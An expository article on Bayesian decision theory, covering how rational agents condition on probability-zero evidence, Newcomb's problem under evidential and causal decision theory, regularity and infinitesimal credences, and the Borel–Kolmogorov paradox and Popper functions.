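# Conditioning on Probability-Zero Evidence in Bayesian Decision Theory

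## Bayes' rule, probability zero and Newcomb's problem

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent learns from evidence and chooses between acts. The agent has degrees of belief, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Both learning and choosing use conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined when an agent observes something to which it had given probability 0.

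Sometimes the undefined conditional probability is a minor problem that a better definition fixes. In other cases the agent needs that probability, as when a player sees an opponent make a move that no rational opponent would make. Philosophers, probability theorists and game theorists have proposed several solutions, which lead to different beliefs and, in some decision problems, different acts.

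### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Lin 2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three rules for a finite set of possibilities: no possibility has a negative credence, the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. An agent's credences before it receives a piece of evidence are its prior, and its credences afterwards are its posterior.

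The ratio formula connects a hypothesis H to a piece of evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The conditional probability of H given E is the share of E's probability that falls on H. Conditioning, often called conditionalization, turns this definition into a rule for learning. Once the agent becomes certain of E, and has learned nothing beyond E, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E.

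In Lin's account of the procedure, the agent first sets its credence to 0 in every possibility incompatible with E. It then multiplies the remaining credences by 1/P(E) so that they again add up to 1. The credences in any two possibilities compatible with E keep their old ratio, which seems right, since E gave no reason to favour either.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, gives an example in the chapter *Further Constraints on Rational Belief*. In some population, 2% of women have breast cancer. A test detects 95% of the cancers but also comes out positive for 10% of the women without cancer. Among 1,000 women from this population, about 20 have cancer, and 19 of them test positive. Of the other 980, 98 test positive. So 19 of the 117 positive results belong to women with cancer, and if a woman tests positive, the credence that she has cancer should rise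 from 0.02 to about 0.16. The ratio formula gives the same figure, since P(cancer and positive) / P(positive) = 0.019 / 0.117 ≈ 0.16.

The likelihood ratio can be used to get the same result. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, here 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Joyce (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, gives the rule that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds of cancer were 2 to 98. Multiplying by 9.5 gives 19 to 98, which is again a probability of 0.16. One advantage of this form is that it separates the agent's earlier opinion from the contribution of the evidence, so two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is can still agree on the likelihood ratio.

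All of this requires P(E) to be greater than 0, and Lin and Joyce both include this condition in their definitions. If P(E) is 0, the possibilities that remain after the first step have a total credence of 0, and no factor can scale that up to 1. Using odds does not avoid the problem, because when two hypotheses both give the evidence probability 0, their likelihood ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

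### Three kinds of zero

"Probability zero" covers at least three situations, and people often run them together.

If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that its tip lands in a given region is that region's share of the board's area. A single point has no area, so the probability of hitting it is 0. But the dart does land on some point, so an outcome with probability 0 can still happen.

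Such zeros are hard to avoid once there are enough possibilities. Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that no more than n mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability above 1/n. So at most countably many outcomes (as many as there are whole numbers) can have positive probability, and a dartboard has far more points than that. Easwaran uses the example of a random point on a globe. Given that the point lies on a particular line of longitude, the probability that it is in the northern hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the line has probability 0, so the ratio formula cannot give this answer.

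Easwaran distinguishes this from conditions that an agent has ruled out altogether. Someone who has learned that a coin landed heads assigns tails probability 0. The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks that the probability of tails given tails is still 1 for that person. Easwaran doubts that the expression has a clear meaning, since nobody updates on something they have fully ruled out. On Easwaran's view, an agent who was certain of heads and now has to take tails seriously needs a separate process of belief revision, withdrawing the old certainty before updating. This is a fair account of an agent who was right to rule tails out, but it leaves open how an agent should withdraw the certainty when the coin in fact landed tails.

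In a more extreme case, no possibility makes the condition true. Pruss (2026), in *More on wagers for the perfectly rational*, calls conditioning on such an empty event nonsense, whereas conditioning on the exact resting point of a spinner is only a technical problem.

The dart shows what a zero can mean. It is a further matter whether the zero sits on a hypothesis or on the evidence, and one example will do for both. An agent is about to draw balls from a bag of ten, putting each ball back before drawing the next. It considers three hypotheses:

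| Contents of the bag | Prior |
|---|---|
| Ten red | 1/2 |
| Five red, five white | 1/2 |
| Nine white, one green | 0 |

The agent draws ten white balls in a row. The chance of this was about 0.35 on the nine-white hypothesis and 1 in 1,024 on the five-white hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio favours the nine-white bag by about 357 to 1. But the nine-white bag is a zero-prior hypothesis, and its prior of 0 is still 0 when multiplied by 357. The ratio formula still applies, because ten whites had a positive prior probability (1 in 2,048), and it gives posteriors of 1 for the five-white bag and 0 for the other two. Joyce's "preservation of certainties" is the same fact stated in terms of probability 1. A proposition with probability 1 keeps it through any conditioning, so its negation stays at 0.

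Now the eleventh ball comes up green. The agent gave credence to only two bags, and neither contains a green ball, so P(green) and P(nine-white bag and green) are both 0. The posterior for the nine-white bag is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. An onlooker would conclude that the bag holds nine white balls and one green ball, or perhaps that somebody tampered with it, but the formula supports neither conclusion. The green ball is zero-probability evidence, an observation to which the agent's prior gave probability 0.

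So the agent can still update when a hypothesis has a prior of zero, but not when the evidence has probability zero. The zero-prior hypothesis may well be more dangerous in practice, because the agent gets no sign of the error. After ten white balls it is certain of the wrong bag and every calculation has gone through, whereas the green ball at least makes the failure visible.

Some zero priors do not cause this sort of harm. Lin describes an agent who spreads its credence evenly over a coin's possible biases, from 0 to 1. Its credence that the bias lies in a given interval equals the interval's length, so its credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0. No run of tosses will raise that 0, but tosses can push its credence in a narrow interval around one half arbitrarily close to 1, which is enough for most purposes. Lin sees nothing incoherent in such an agent, although it violates regularity,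 the rule that only contradictions get probability 0.

An exact measurement of where the dart landed can also provide evidence that had probability zero. An agent who learns the position only to the nearest millimetre never receives such evidence from the dart.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the decision problem that bears his name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, and has left it empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this. Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, lays out the payoffs as follows:

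| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The two main theories of rational choice differ on which of these facts should determine the choice.

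Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. With u for utility and S for the possible states of the world, the value of an act A is

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S given A) × u(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act that it expects to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Let each K be a full description of the things outside the agent's influence. Then

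U(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × u(A and K)

If K and A together leave the outcome open, as when a coin has yet to land, u(A and K) is itself an average, in which CDT weights each remaining possibility C by P(C given K and A). This version of CDT follows Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. An earlier version, which Robert Stalnaker proposed to Lewis in a 1972 letter, uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, then S would obtain". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a common notation, where the two theories differ only in how they weight the factors outside the agent's influence. EDT uses P(K given A), and CDT uses P(K).

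Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. For EDT the sums are

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favors one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

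For CDT the contents of the opaque box lie outside the agent's influence, so the same probability has to appear in both sums. Call the agent's credence that the million is there p:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's 99% accuracy affects the expected values only through p, which depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to make either choice, p = 0.5, and one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent is sure it will take both boxes, p = 0.01, and the values fall to $10,000 and $11,000.

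Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers argue from the record that it is better to be among the people who get the million. In Schwarz's textbook, the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard reply by analogy: business-class passengers are richer than those in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. The chapter also describes a hypothetical friend who can see into the opaque box and will advise taking both boxes whether it is empty or full. EDT thus recommends an act that the agent knows a better-informed friend would advise against. Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since it favours acts that are good news over acts that do good. Isaacs and Levinstein share the complaint but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to prove it, because other theories recommend one box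 for reasons unrelated to seeking good news.

### Zero in observations and in acts

A zero probability in one of these sums need not cause trouble. If the predictor's accuracy rises from 99% to 100%, P(million given both boxes) becomes 0, and EDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. The difficulty arises when the condition itself has probability zero.

This can happen because of what the agent observes. Before choosing, an agent conditions on its observations, and both EDT and CDT use the resulting posterior to calculate expected utilities. If an observation had prior probability 0, as it would for someone who was certain that a predictor would never err and then saw it err, the ratio formula does not define a posterior. Every act's expected utility is then undefined under both theories.

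Probability zero can also arise from the acts themselves, because EDT divides by P(A), the agent's credence that it will perform A. Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, describes an agent who will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, and who can either leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has probability 3/4. Leaving it fair is worth $3 and loading it is worth $2, so a perfectly rational agent leaves it fair. But if the agent knows that it is perfectly rational, it gives loading the coin probability 0. P(heads given loading) is then undefined, so EDT can no longer calculate the $2 value that justified the choice. Pruss adds that CDT has the same problem here. Nothing outside the agent's influence settles how the coin lands, so CDT also needs the probability of heads given an act that the agent is sure not to perform.

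The same difficulty arises in the EDT calculation for Newcomb's problem. An agent who becomes certain of taking one box gives two-boxing probability 0, so under the ratio formula the expected value of two-boxing is undefined rather than $11,000. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, uses a choice between a donut and a year of torture to test the objection that real agents are never quite certain of what they will do. An ordinary person might say that the chance of their picking the torture is zero, and for that person EDT has no value for the torture to compare with the donut's.

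## Whether a rational agent may give anything probability zero

One response is that a rational agent never meets zero-probability evidence, because it gave every possibility some credence at the start. On this view, the agent with the bag of balls made its mistake before the first draw, when it gave the bag of nine white balls and one green ball a prior of 0. If it had given that bag a prior of one in a million and divided the rest equally between the other two, ten white balls in a row would have raised the bag's probability to about 0.0007, twenty to about 0.2, and thirty to about 0.99. A green ball at any stage would have raised it to 1.

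Cromwell's rule advises against giving any hypothesis probability zero unless logic rules it out. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. An agent may give this a probability of one in a million, but an agent that gives it zero will remain unconvinced even if astronauts return with samples of the cheese.

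Cromwell's rule is a form of regularity, which Hájek, in *Staying Regular*, treats as the principle that if something is possible, it has positive probability. How demanding this is depends on what "possible" means. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wanted a positive initial credence in every proposition that is true at some possible world. A weaker version requires positive credence only in whatever the agent has not ruled out.

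### Arguments for regularity

Lewis gave two short arguments in 1980, and Brian Skyrms published similar ones the same year. The first is that an agent should be able to condition on anything that might turn out to be true, which the ratio formula allows only if every such thing has a positive probability. The second is that an agent who gives a hypothesis a zero prior would "stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence, as happened with the nine-white bag.

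Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects a premise shared by both arguments, that conditional probability is just the ratio. If conditional probability is primitive, an agent can condition on evidence that had probability 0, and such evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability above 0. If no one could observe such evidence, Easwaran sees nothing stubborn in keeping the hypothesis at 0. That seems right for the exact landing point of a dart. It is less convincing for the nine-white bag, since thirty white balls in a row are observable and ought to persuade anyone. This is a reason to give some credence to unlikely bags, but it is far from enough to justify a rule about every possibility.

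An older argument uses bets. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony both published versions in 1955. An agent with credence 0 that the next ball will be green should regard $0 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the agent sells the ticket at that price, it has accepted a bet that it cannot win, because it loses $1 if the ball is green and gains nothing otherwise.

An agent is strictly coherent if there is no set of bets, at prices it considers fair, on which it "can at best lose nothing" and loses something in at least one possible case. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* quotes this definition of the failure from Shimony. Ordinary coherence is weaker, since it only excludes a set of bets that loses in every case, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

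With finitely many possibilities, an agent that obeys the rules of probability is strictly coherent exactly when it is regular. The green ticket example shows that a strictly coherent agent must be regular. The converse holds because any set of bets at fair prices has an expected value of 0. If every possibility has positive probability, a set of bets that loses in some possibilities and gains in none has a negative expected value, so its prices can't all be fair. Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018) prove a similar equivalence in *Strict coherence on many-valued events* for logics in which an event can be partly true.

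Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, thinks the seller of the green ticket has little to worry about, since it gives the loss probability 0. Easwaran thinks this dismisses the problem too easily, because the agent still runs a risk for no possible reward. He replies instead that under expected utility theory an agent should buy below its fair price and sell above it, but the theory need not require or forbid a trade at exactly that price. The argument for ordinary coherence still works after this change. If three bets at fair prices together lose the agent 5 cents in every case, somebody can shift each price by a cent in the agent's favour, so that it wants each bet, and it will still lose 2 cents. The argument from the green ticket fails, because an agent who sells it for 1 cent might gain the cent. At a price of $0, the agent can buy the ticket and refuse to sell it, since buying might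 win and selling might lose.

Another argument for regularity is that a dart's hitting a particular point seems more likely than a contradiction, so the two should not both have credence 0. Easwaran suspects that this thought, though seldom spelled out, motivates most defenders of regularity. He answers that an agent's state of belief includes a set of possibilities as well as a number for each proposition, and some possibility makes the dart proposition true whereas none makes the contradiction true. So one could rank p above q if p has the higher probability, or if q covers only some of the possibilities that p covers. One could also rank propositions by conditional probability. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) offers a counterexample to these proposals, which rank the possible above the impossible but, Thong argues, get other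 comparisons wrong. Even if Thong is right, it follows only that nobody has yet found the correct ranking, not that the ranking must depend solely on the number assigned to each proposition.

### Too many possibilities

Regularity also conflicts with the limit behind the example of the random point on a globe, which is that only countably many mutually exclusive possibilities can have positive probability. For any positive whole number n, fewer than n of the possibilities can have a probability above 1/n, because n such probabilities would sum to more than 1. So at most one possibility can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have one above 1/3, and so on.

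Every positive real number is above 1/n for some positive integer n. One can therefore list all the possibilities that have positive probability by writing down those with probability above 1/2, then the new ones above 1/3, then the new ones above 1/4, and so on. Each step adds finitely many, and every possibility with positive probability appears after finitely many steps. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the points on a line, so all but countably many of the points on a dartboard have probability 0, however the agent distributes its credence.

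Earman considers this the most pressing objection, on the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. With countably many possibilities, an agent can meet the demand, for example by assigning probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the whole numbers. But it could not assign them all the same positive probability, because any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds 1.

Easwaran uses the exact value of a physical constant as a more realistic case, which avoids the possible objection that no real agent has opinions about infinitely sharp darts. Measurements leave a range of values open, and for any n, a scientist can divide that range into n intervals that seem about equally likely. The scientist's credence in any single value therefore can't be much above 1/n, however large n is, although one of those values is presumably the true one.

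### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms proposed to keep regularity by letting probabilities be hyperreal numbers. The hyperreals, which the logician Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s, extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n.

Robinson's result can be proved with the compactness theorem of logic. The proof starts with all the true statements about real numbers that generalise over numbers but not over sets of numbers. It then adds statements that a new number c is above 0, below 1, below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection of all these statements is true if c is a small enough positive real number. The compactness theorem says that if every finite selection of such statements can be true together, then all of them can. So there is a number system in which c is smaller than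 every 1/n but still above 0, and in which the usual algebra holds.

In 1969 Bernstein and Wattenberg used hyperreals to give every point of an interval the same infinitesimal probability ε, and every subinterval a probability infinitesimally close to its length. The ratio formula then works for points. If the agent learns that a dart hit one of two particular points, its credence that the dart hit the left one is ε/(2ε), or 1/2.

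No single system of infinitesimals is enough for every problem. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, states the result that for any fixed set of values, a large enough set of possibilities has no regular assignment. Thomas Hofweber replied that the values need not be fixed in advance. Earman reports that Hofweber proved that for any set of possibilities, some hyperreal system provides a regular probability. This answers Pruss's point, but it lets the meaning of "credence" vary with the problem.

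### An infinite run of heads

A different objection comes from Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads*. Somebody tosses two fair coins once a second, for ever. The first coin's tosses begin at second 1, and the second coin's at second 2. There are three events to compare:

- All: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- Rest: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
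- Second: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

In Easwaran's presentation the argument has three premises.

1. P(All) = P(Second). Each event is an endless run of heads from a fair coin, and the moment at which the run begins should make no difference.
2. P(Second) = P(Rest). These two runs consist of tosses at exactly the same seconds.
3. P(All) = ½ × P(Rest). All requires one more head than Rest does, on an independent toss with probability 1/2.

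Together, these premises imply that P(All) is half of itself, so it must be 0. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't help, because half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal. Yet the coin could land heads every time, since this sequence is no less possible than any other. If the premises are true, regularity fails even when probabilities can be hyperreal.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. Ruth Weintraub, in a 2008 reply, denied the first and held that Second is more probable than All. This has some plausibility, since by the clock the second coin has one toss fewer. Colin Howson attacked the idea behind the first two premises, that events with the same structure must have the same probability. His *A Better Way of Framing Williamson’s Coin-Tossing Argument* (2022) maintains that these events do not have the same structure, and that the argument still fails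 when restated in the standard mathematical model of repeated tosses.

Dorr's *The Eternal Coin* raises a related doubt. The first coin's sequence has a beginning but no end, so a run of heads from the first toss onwards differs from a run from the second toss onwards in its relation to the beginning, and it is not clear why an agent's credences should ignore that difference. Dorr's own coin avoids the difficulty because its tosses go back forever as well as forward. "Heads every day from today" and "heads every day from tomorrow" then look perfectly alike, since neither run is nearer to a beginning. But a defender of infinitesimals who thinks today's toss is fair must treat the first as exactly half as probable as the second.

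Dorr then separates two senses of "equally likely". Two hypotheses are equally likely in the weak sense if they have the same credence, and in the strong sense if they have the same credence given that at least one of them is true. Heads from today and heads from tomorrow can be equally likely in the weak sense, with credence 0 each. But given that at least one is true, heads from tomorrow is certain and heads from today has credence 1/2. An agent with real-valued credences and primitive conditional probabilities can therefore treat them as equally likely in the weak sense but not in the strong sense, whereas an agent with infinitesimals has to give them different unconditional credences.

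Williamson's argument is not a refutation, since a defender of regularity can reject a symmetry premise. But the defender would then have to reject similar premises in cases other than eternal coins. Suppose a fair spinner can stop anywhere on a circle, and points are marked at 0, 1, 2, 3 radians and so on without end. A full turn is 2π radians, which is irrational, so no two marks coincide. Rotating the whole set of marks by 1 radian gives the original set without the point at 0. If that point has positive probability, however small, the rotated set is less probable than the original, although the spinner is fair and the sets differ only by a rotation. Matthew Parker's *More trouble for regular probabilities* proves results of this kind for simple, bounded sets, and concludes that physical laws which are the same at all places and times cannot determine regular chances, which is a serious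 drawback of insisting on regularity.

### Which infinitesimal?

Hájek objects that infinitesimal credences are "ineffable". If someone claims to give a point on the dartboard an infinitesimal credence, there seems to be no way to say which infinitesimal it is or why it is not half as large.

Easwaran uses this to argue that no physical agent has infinitesimal credences in ordinary propositions. An agent's credences depend on physical facts, and real numbers describe all physical quantities. So if the agent had infinitesimal credences, some function would map real numbers to infinitesimals. But without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without providing a way to construct them, standard set theory cannot prove that such a function exists. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complicated that its existence depends on this axiom.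 He grants that somebody could dispute his premises about physics and the mind, but asks why anyone would do so just to protect a principle of epistemology. He does not object to using infinitesimals as a device for calculation.

This argument depends on the assumption that credences are facts about an agent. Someone who regards hyperreals as a convenient model of ideal belief, with more detail than any believer has, can accept most of what Easwaran says.

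### Hypotheses the agent has not thought of

A finite agent never receives an infinite run of coin tosses as evidence. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that these much-discussed cases do not come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary real-valued probabilities can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that do. A coin of unknown bias shows how this might work. An agent that takes exact fairness seriously can put a credence of 0.1 on a bias of exactly one half and spread the other 0.9 over the remaining values. It can give positive credence to any value it has a reason to single out, though not to every value.

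Infinitesimals are of little use to such an agent. Easwaran points out that ordinary evidence cannot raise an infinitesimal prior to an ordinary probability, just as it cannot raise a prior of zero. If the nine-white bag has an infinitesimal prior of ε, ten white balls raise it to about 714ε, which is still infinitesimal, and even a million white balls would leave it infinitesimal. Only a green ball, itself evidence of infinitesimal probability, can raise it to an ordinary number. A prior of one in a million helped in the first example, but the agent had to have thought of the bag to assign it.

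Regularity in its weaker sense does not require this. An agent that never considered a nine-white bag can give positive credence to each of the two bags it does consider, and so have a positive credence in everything it recognises as possible. It is perfectly regular and just as badly placed when the green ball appears. Hájek's abstract on PhilEvents lists two ways of violating regularity: an agent can give a possibility probability 0, or give it no probability at all. An agent that has never conceived of a hypothesis is in the second position if the possibility counts by some standard other than its own. The stronger sense, which covers every possible world, would protect the agent, but no finite agent can list the possible worlds. (Even an agent that managed it would lose its regularity with the first piece of evidence, as Earman observes, because conditioning sends everything incompatible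 with the evidence to 0.)

The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", which is true whenever none of the named hypotheses is. Suppose the agent gives 0.495 to each of its two bags and 0.01 to the catch-all, and then draws ten white balls. To update, it needs a probability for drawing ten white balls if the catch-all is true. Easwaran states the general requirement in work on conditional probability, which is that each hypothesis must give a probability to each piece of possible evidence. Here the result of the update depends almost entirely on the number the agent supplies.

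| Probability of ten whites, given "something else" | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 1,024, as for the five-white bag | 0.02 |
| 0.35, as for the nine-white bag | 0.88 |
| 1, as for a bag of ten white balls | 0.95 |

In principle, the probability of the evidence given the catch-all is an average of its probabilities under the hypotheses the catch-all contains, weighted by how probable each hypothesis would be if the catch-all were true. The agent cannot calculate this average because it has not thought of those hypotheses, which is why it has a catch-all. It can still compare its two named bags, since the odds between them do not involve the catch-all, and that would be enough if one of them were the true one.

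When the green ball comes up, the agent with the catch-all can update, as long as it had given green some positive probability under "something else". The probability of the catch-all then goes to 1, however unlikely green was under it. The agent has learned that its list was wrong, which the agent with only two bags could not learn by conditioning. But being certain of "something else" is not enough to price a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is white. The ticket is worth 90 cents if the bag holds nine white balls and one green, but it could be worth almost anything if somebody is swapping the balls between draws.

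## Mathematical rules for conditioning on an event of probability zero

When the green ball came up, the ratio formula gave 0/0. Most attempts at a repair begin by turning the formula into a product, which involves no division:

P(H given E) × P(E) = P(H and E)

The product rule is P(H and E) = P(H given E) × P(E). If P(E) is positive, this is equivalent to the ratio formula, P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E). If P(E) is 0, both sides of the product rule are 0 whatever P(H given E) is, so the rule allows every number from 0 to 1 and the agent needs something else to choose one. Andrei Kolmogorov's theory uses what the agent might have observed instead of E. Karl Popper's theory takes conditional probabilities as given from the start. Lexicographic probability gives the agent an ordered list of backup priors.

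### Three answers for one circle

Émile Borel described the standard test case in 1909, and Kolmogorov took it up in 1933. A random point falls on a sphere, and the probability that it falls in any region is that region's share of the surface. An agent then learns that the point lies on C, a great circle through the north and south poles. How confident should the agent be that the point is within 30° of the equator?

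If probability is proportional to length along the circle, the answer is 1/3, because 120 of the circle's 360 degrees lie within 30° of the equator. But suppose the agent learned about C from an instrument that reports which circle through the poles the point is on. Real instruments have limited precision, so the agent learns only that the point is in one of two thin slices on opposite sides of the sphere, shaped like orange segments. The slices are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles, so more of their area lies near the equator.

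The exact figure comes from the density of the random point. At latitude y and longitude x, in radians, the density is cos(y)/4π, because circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. Given the longitude, the probability that the latitude lies between a and b is therefore

(sin b − sin a) / 2

For latitudes from −30° to 30°, this is 1/2 no matter how thin the slices are, so 1/2 seems to be the right answer in the limit as well.

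Now suppose that the instrument reports how far the point is from C. A reading close to zero picks out a band of constant width around C. The band's area is spread evenly along C, so the answer is 1/3 after all. The instrument could instead report which great circle the point is on, among those that pass through the two places where C crosses the ordinary equator. The slices then taper in the region the agent is asking about, so the answer is 1 − sin 60°, or about 0.13.

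| What the instrument reports | Credence that the point is within 30° of the equator |
|---|---|
| Which circle through the north and south poles the point is on | 1/2 |
| How far the point is from C | 1/3 |
| Which circle the point is on, through the two places where C crosses the equator | 0.13 |

In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, an agent with exact instruments ends up certain in every row that the point is on C.

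### Conditioning relative to a partition

Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probabilities are undefined given an isolated event of probability 0. The agent has to specify which partition the event came from. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as the possible readings of an instrument. P(H given E) then depends on the partition as well as on the hypothesis H and the evidence E.

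Kolmogorov defined conditional probability by a requirement on weighted sums instead of by division. For any collection of readings, the sum of P(H given the reading), weighted by the probability of each reading, must equal the probability that H is true and the reading falls in that collection. When there is a continuum of readings, the sum becomes an integral. Mathematicians call a function that meets this requirement a conditional expectation.

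The cancer test is a simple case. Of the 1,000 women, 117 get a positive result, which leads to a credence of 19/117 in cancer. The other 883 get a negative result, which leads to a credence of 1/883. The weighted average is 0.117 × 19/117 + 0.883 × 1/883 = 0.02, the prior probability of cancer.

On the sphere, the same requirement rules out some answers. Half of the surface lies within 30° of the equator, so an agent's credences that the point is in that band, after learning which circle through the poles it lies on, should average 1/2. They do if the agent adopts a credence of 1/2 for every such circle. If it assigned credence in proportion to length along each circle, the average would be 1/3.

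Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei (2016), in *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, regard this as a full solution and call the puzzle a pseudo-paradox. They prove that no relabelling of the sphere turns the partition behind the uniform answer into the partition behind the cosine-weighted one, so the two answers do not come from describing the same problem in different coordinates. In their view, the uniform answer feels like the only right one because of the sphere's geometric symmetry, which is not part of its structure as a probability space.

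The statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found the dependence on a partition unacceptable, because a statistician who learns that two quantities are equal has to say what follows, and that evidence doesn't specify a partition. Easwaran replies that evidence always comes from a source that could have delivered something else, and that ignoring the alternatives leads to mistakes even in problems where no event has probability zero.

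In his example, two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed in the morning. C asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names A. C reasons that the survivor is now either himself or B, so his own chance of surviving has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But "A will die" and "B will die" can both be true, so they do not form a partition, whereas the guard's two possible answers do. If B is the survivor, the guard has to name A. If C is the survivor, the guard could name either A or B, and suppose he picks at random. The odds that C survives rather than B are therefore 1/2 to 1, so C's chance is still 1/3.

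This is a good reply when the evidence comes from an experiment with known possible results. A more serious limitation of Kolmogorov's rule is that one can change the conditional probabilities on any set of readings whose total probability is 0 without changing any of the averages. As Gyenis and colleagues point out, the rule therefore determines the conditional probabilities for nearly all great circles, but not for any particular one. On the sphere, this is easy to fix by requiring the conditional probabilities to vary smoothly from one circle to the next. Easwaran suggests a general version that uses a continuous density for the agent's credences, but he sees no reason why every reasonable agent's credences should have one.

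The green ball has no neighbouring outcomes that could settle its value in this way. The partition consists of red, white and green, and the agent gave green a probability of 0, so any set of beliefs after a green ball satisfies Kolmogorov's requirement. His theory works well for darts and spinners, but it does not constrain an agent that receives evidence it had not considered.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

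Another approach is to start with P(H given E) for every E that could be true, and to define ordinary probability in terms of it. This is primitive conditional probability. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, gives a compact definition for a finite set of possibilities, with two axioms:

1. For any B that is true in at least one possibility, the probabilities given B obey the ordinary rules of probability, and P(B given B) = 1.
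2. P(A and C given B) = P(A given B and C) × P(C given B), as long as B and C can be true together.

The ordinary probability of A is the probability of A given the set of all possibilities. The ratio formula then follows from the second axiom for every condition with positive probability. For conditions with probability 0, the conditional probabilities are extra information about the agent. For example, an agent can give the bag of nine white balls and one green ball a probability of 0 and still have a credence of 0.9 that the next ball is white given that bag.

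In 2003, Hájek made the best-known case for treating conditional probability as basic. He argued that conditional probability cannot be the ratio, because conditional probabilities are often clear when the ratio does not exist. For example, someone may have no precise credence that a Democrat will win the next US presidential election, but still be sure that an unrelated fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads given that a Democrat wins. A deliberating agent may have no credence in its own acts, but know what each act would make likely. Another example is the probability that the random point on a globe lies in a given region, conditional on its line of longitude.

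Easwaran accepts only the case of the globe. A set of precise probability functions can model an agent with an imprecise credence in a Democratic win, and the ratio is 1/2 on each function. He suggests treating the agent's acts as part of the background that a probability function presupposes, rather than as evidence. The globe case is harder to explain away because the longitude has a precise probability of 0, even though nobody has ruled that longitude out.

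Several theories take conditional probability as basic, but they differ in what they let an agent condition on. Popper's theory, whose mature version dates from 1959, assigns probabilities to sentences. Its six axioms contain symbols for "and" and "not" but assume nothing about their logic, which Popper derived from the axioms. In a Popper function, a sentence is "abnormal" if conditioning on it gives every sentence probability 1, including the abnormal sentence's own negation. All contradictions are abnormal.

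As Easwaran notes, this means Popper functions don't help the agent who was certain that a coin landed heads and then learns that it landed tails. Its new credences would be conditional on "heads and tails", a contradiction, so it would have credence 1 in every proposition. An agent can use a Popper function to update on evidence that it had considered infinitely unlikely, but not on evidence that contradicts what it has already learned.

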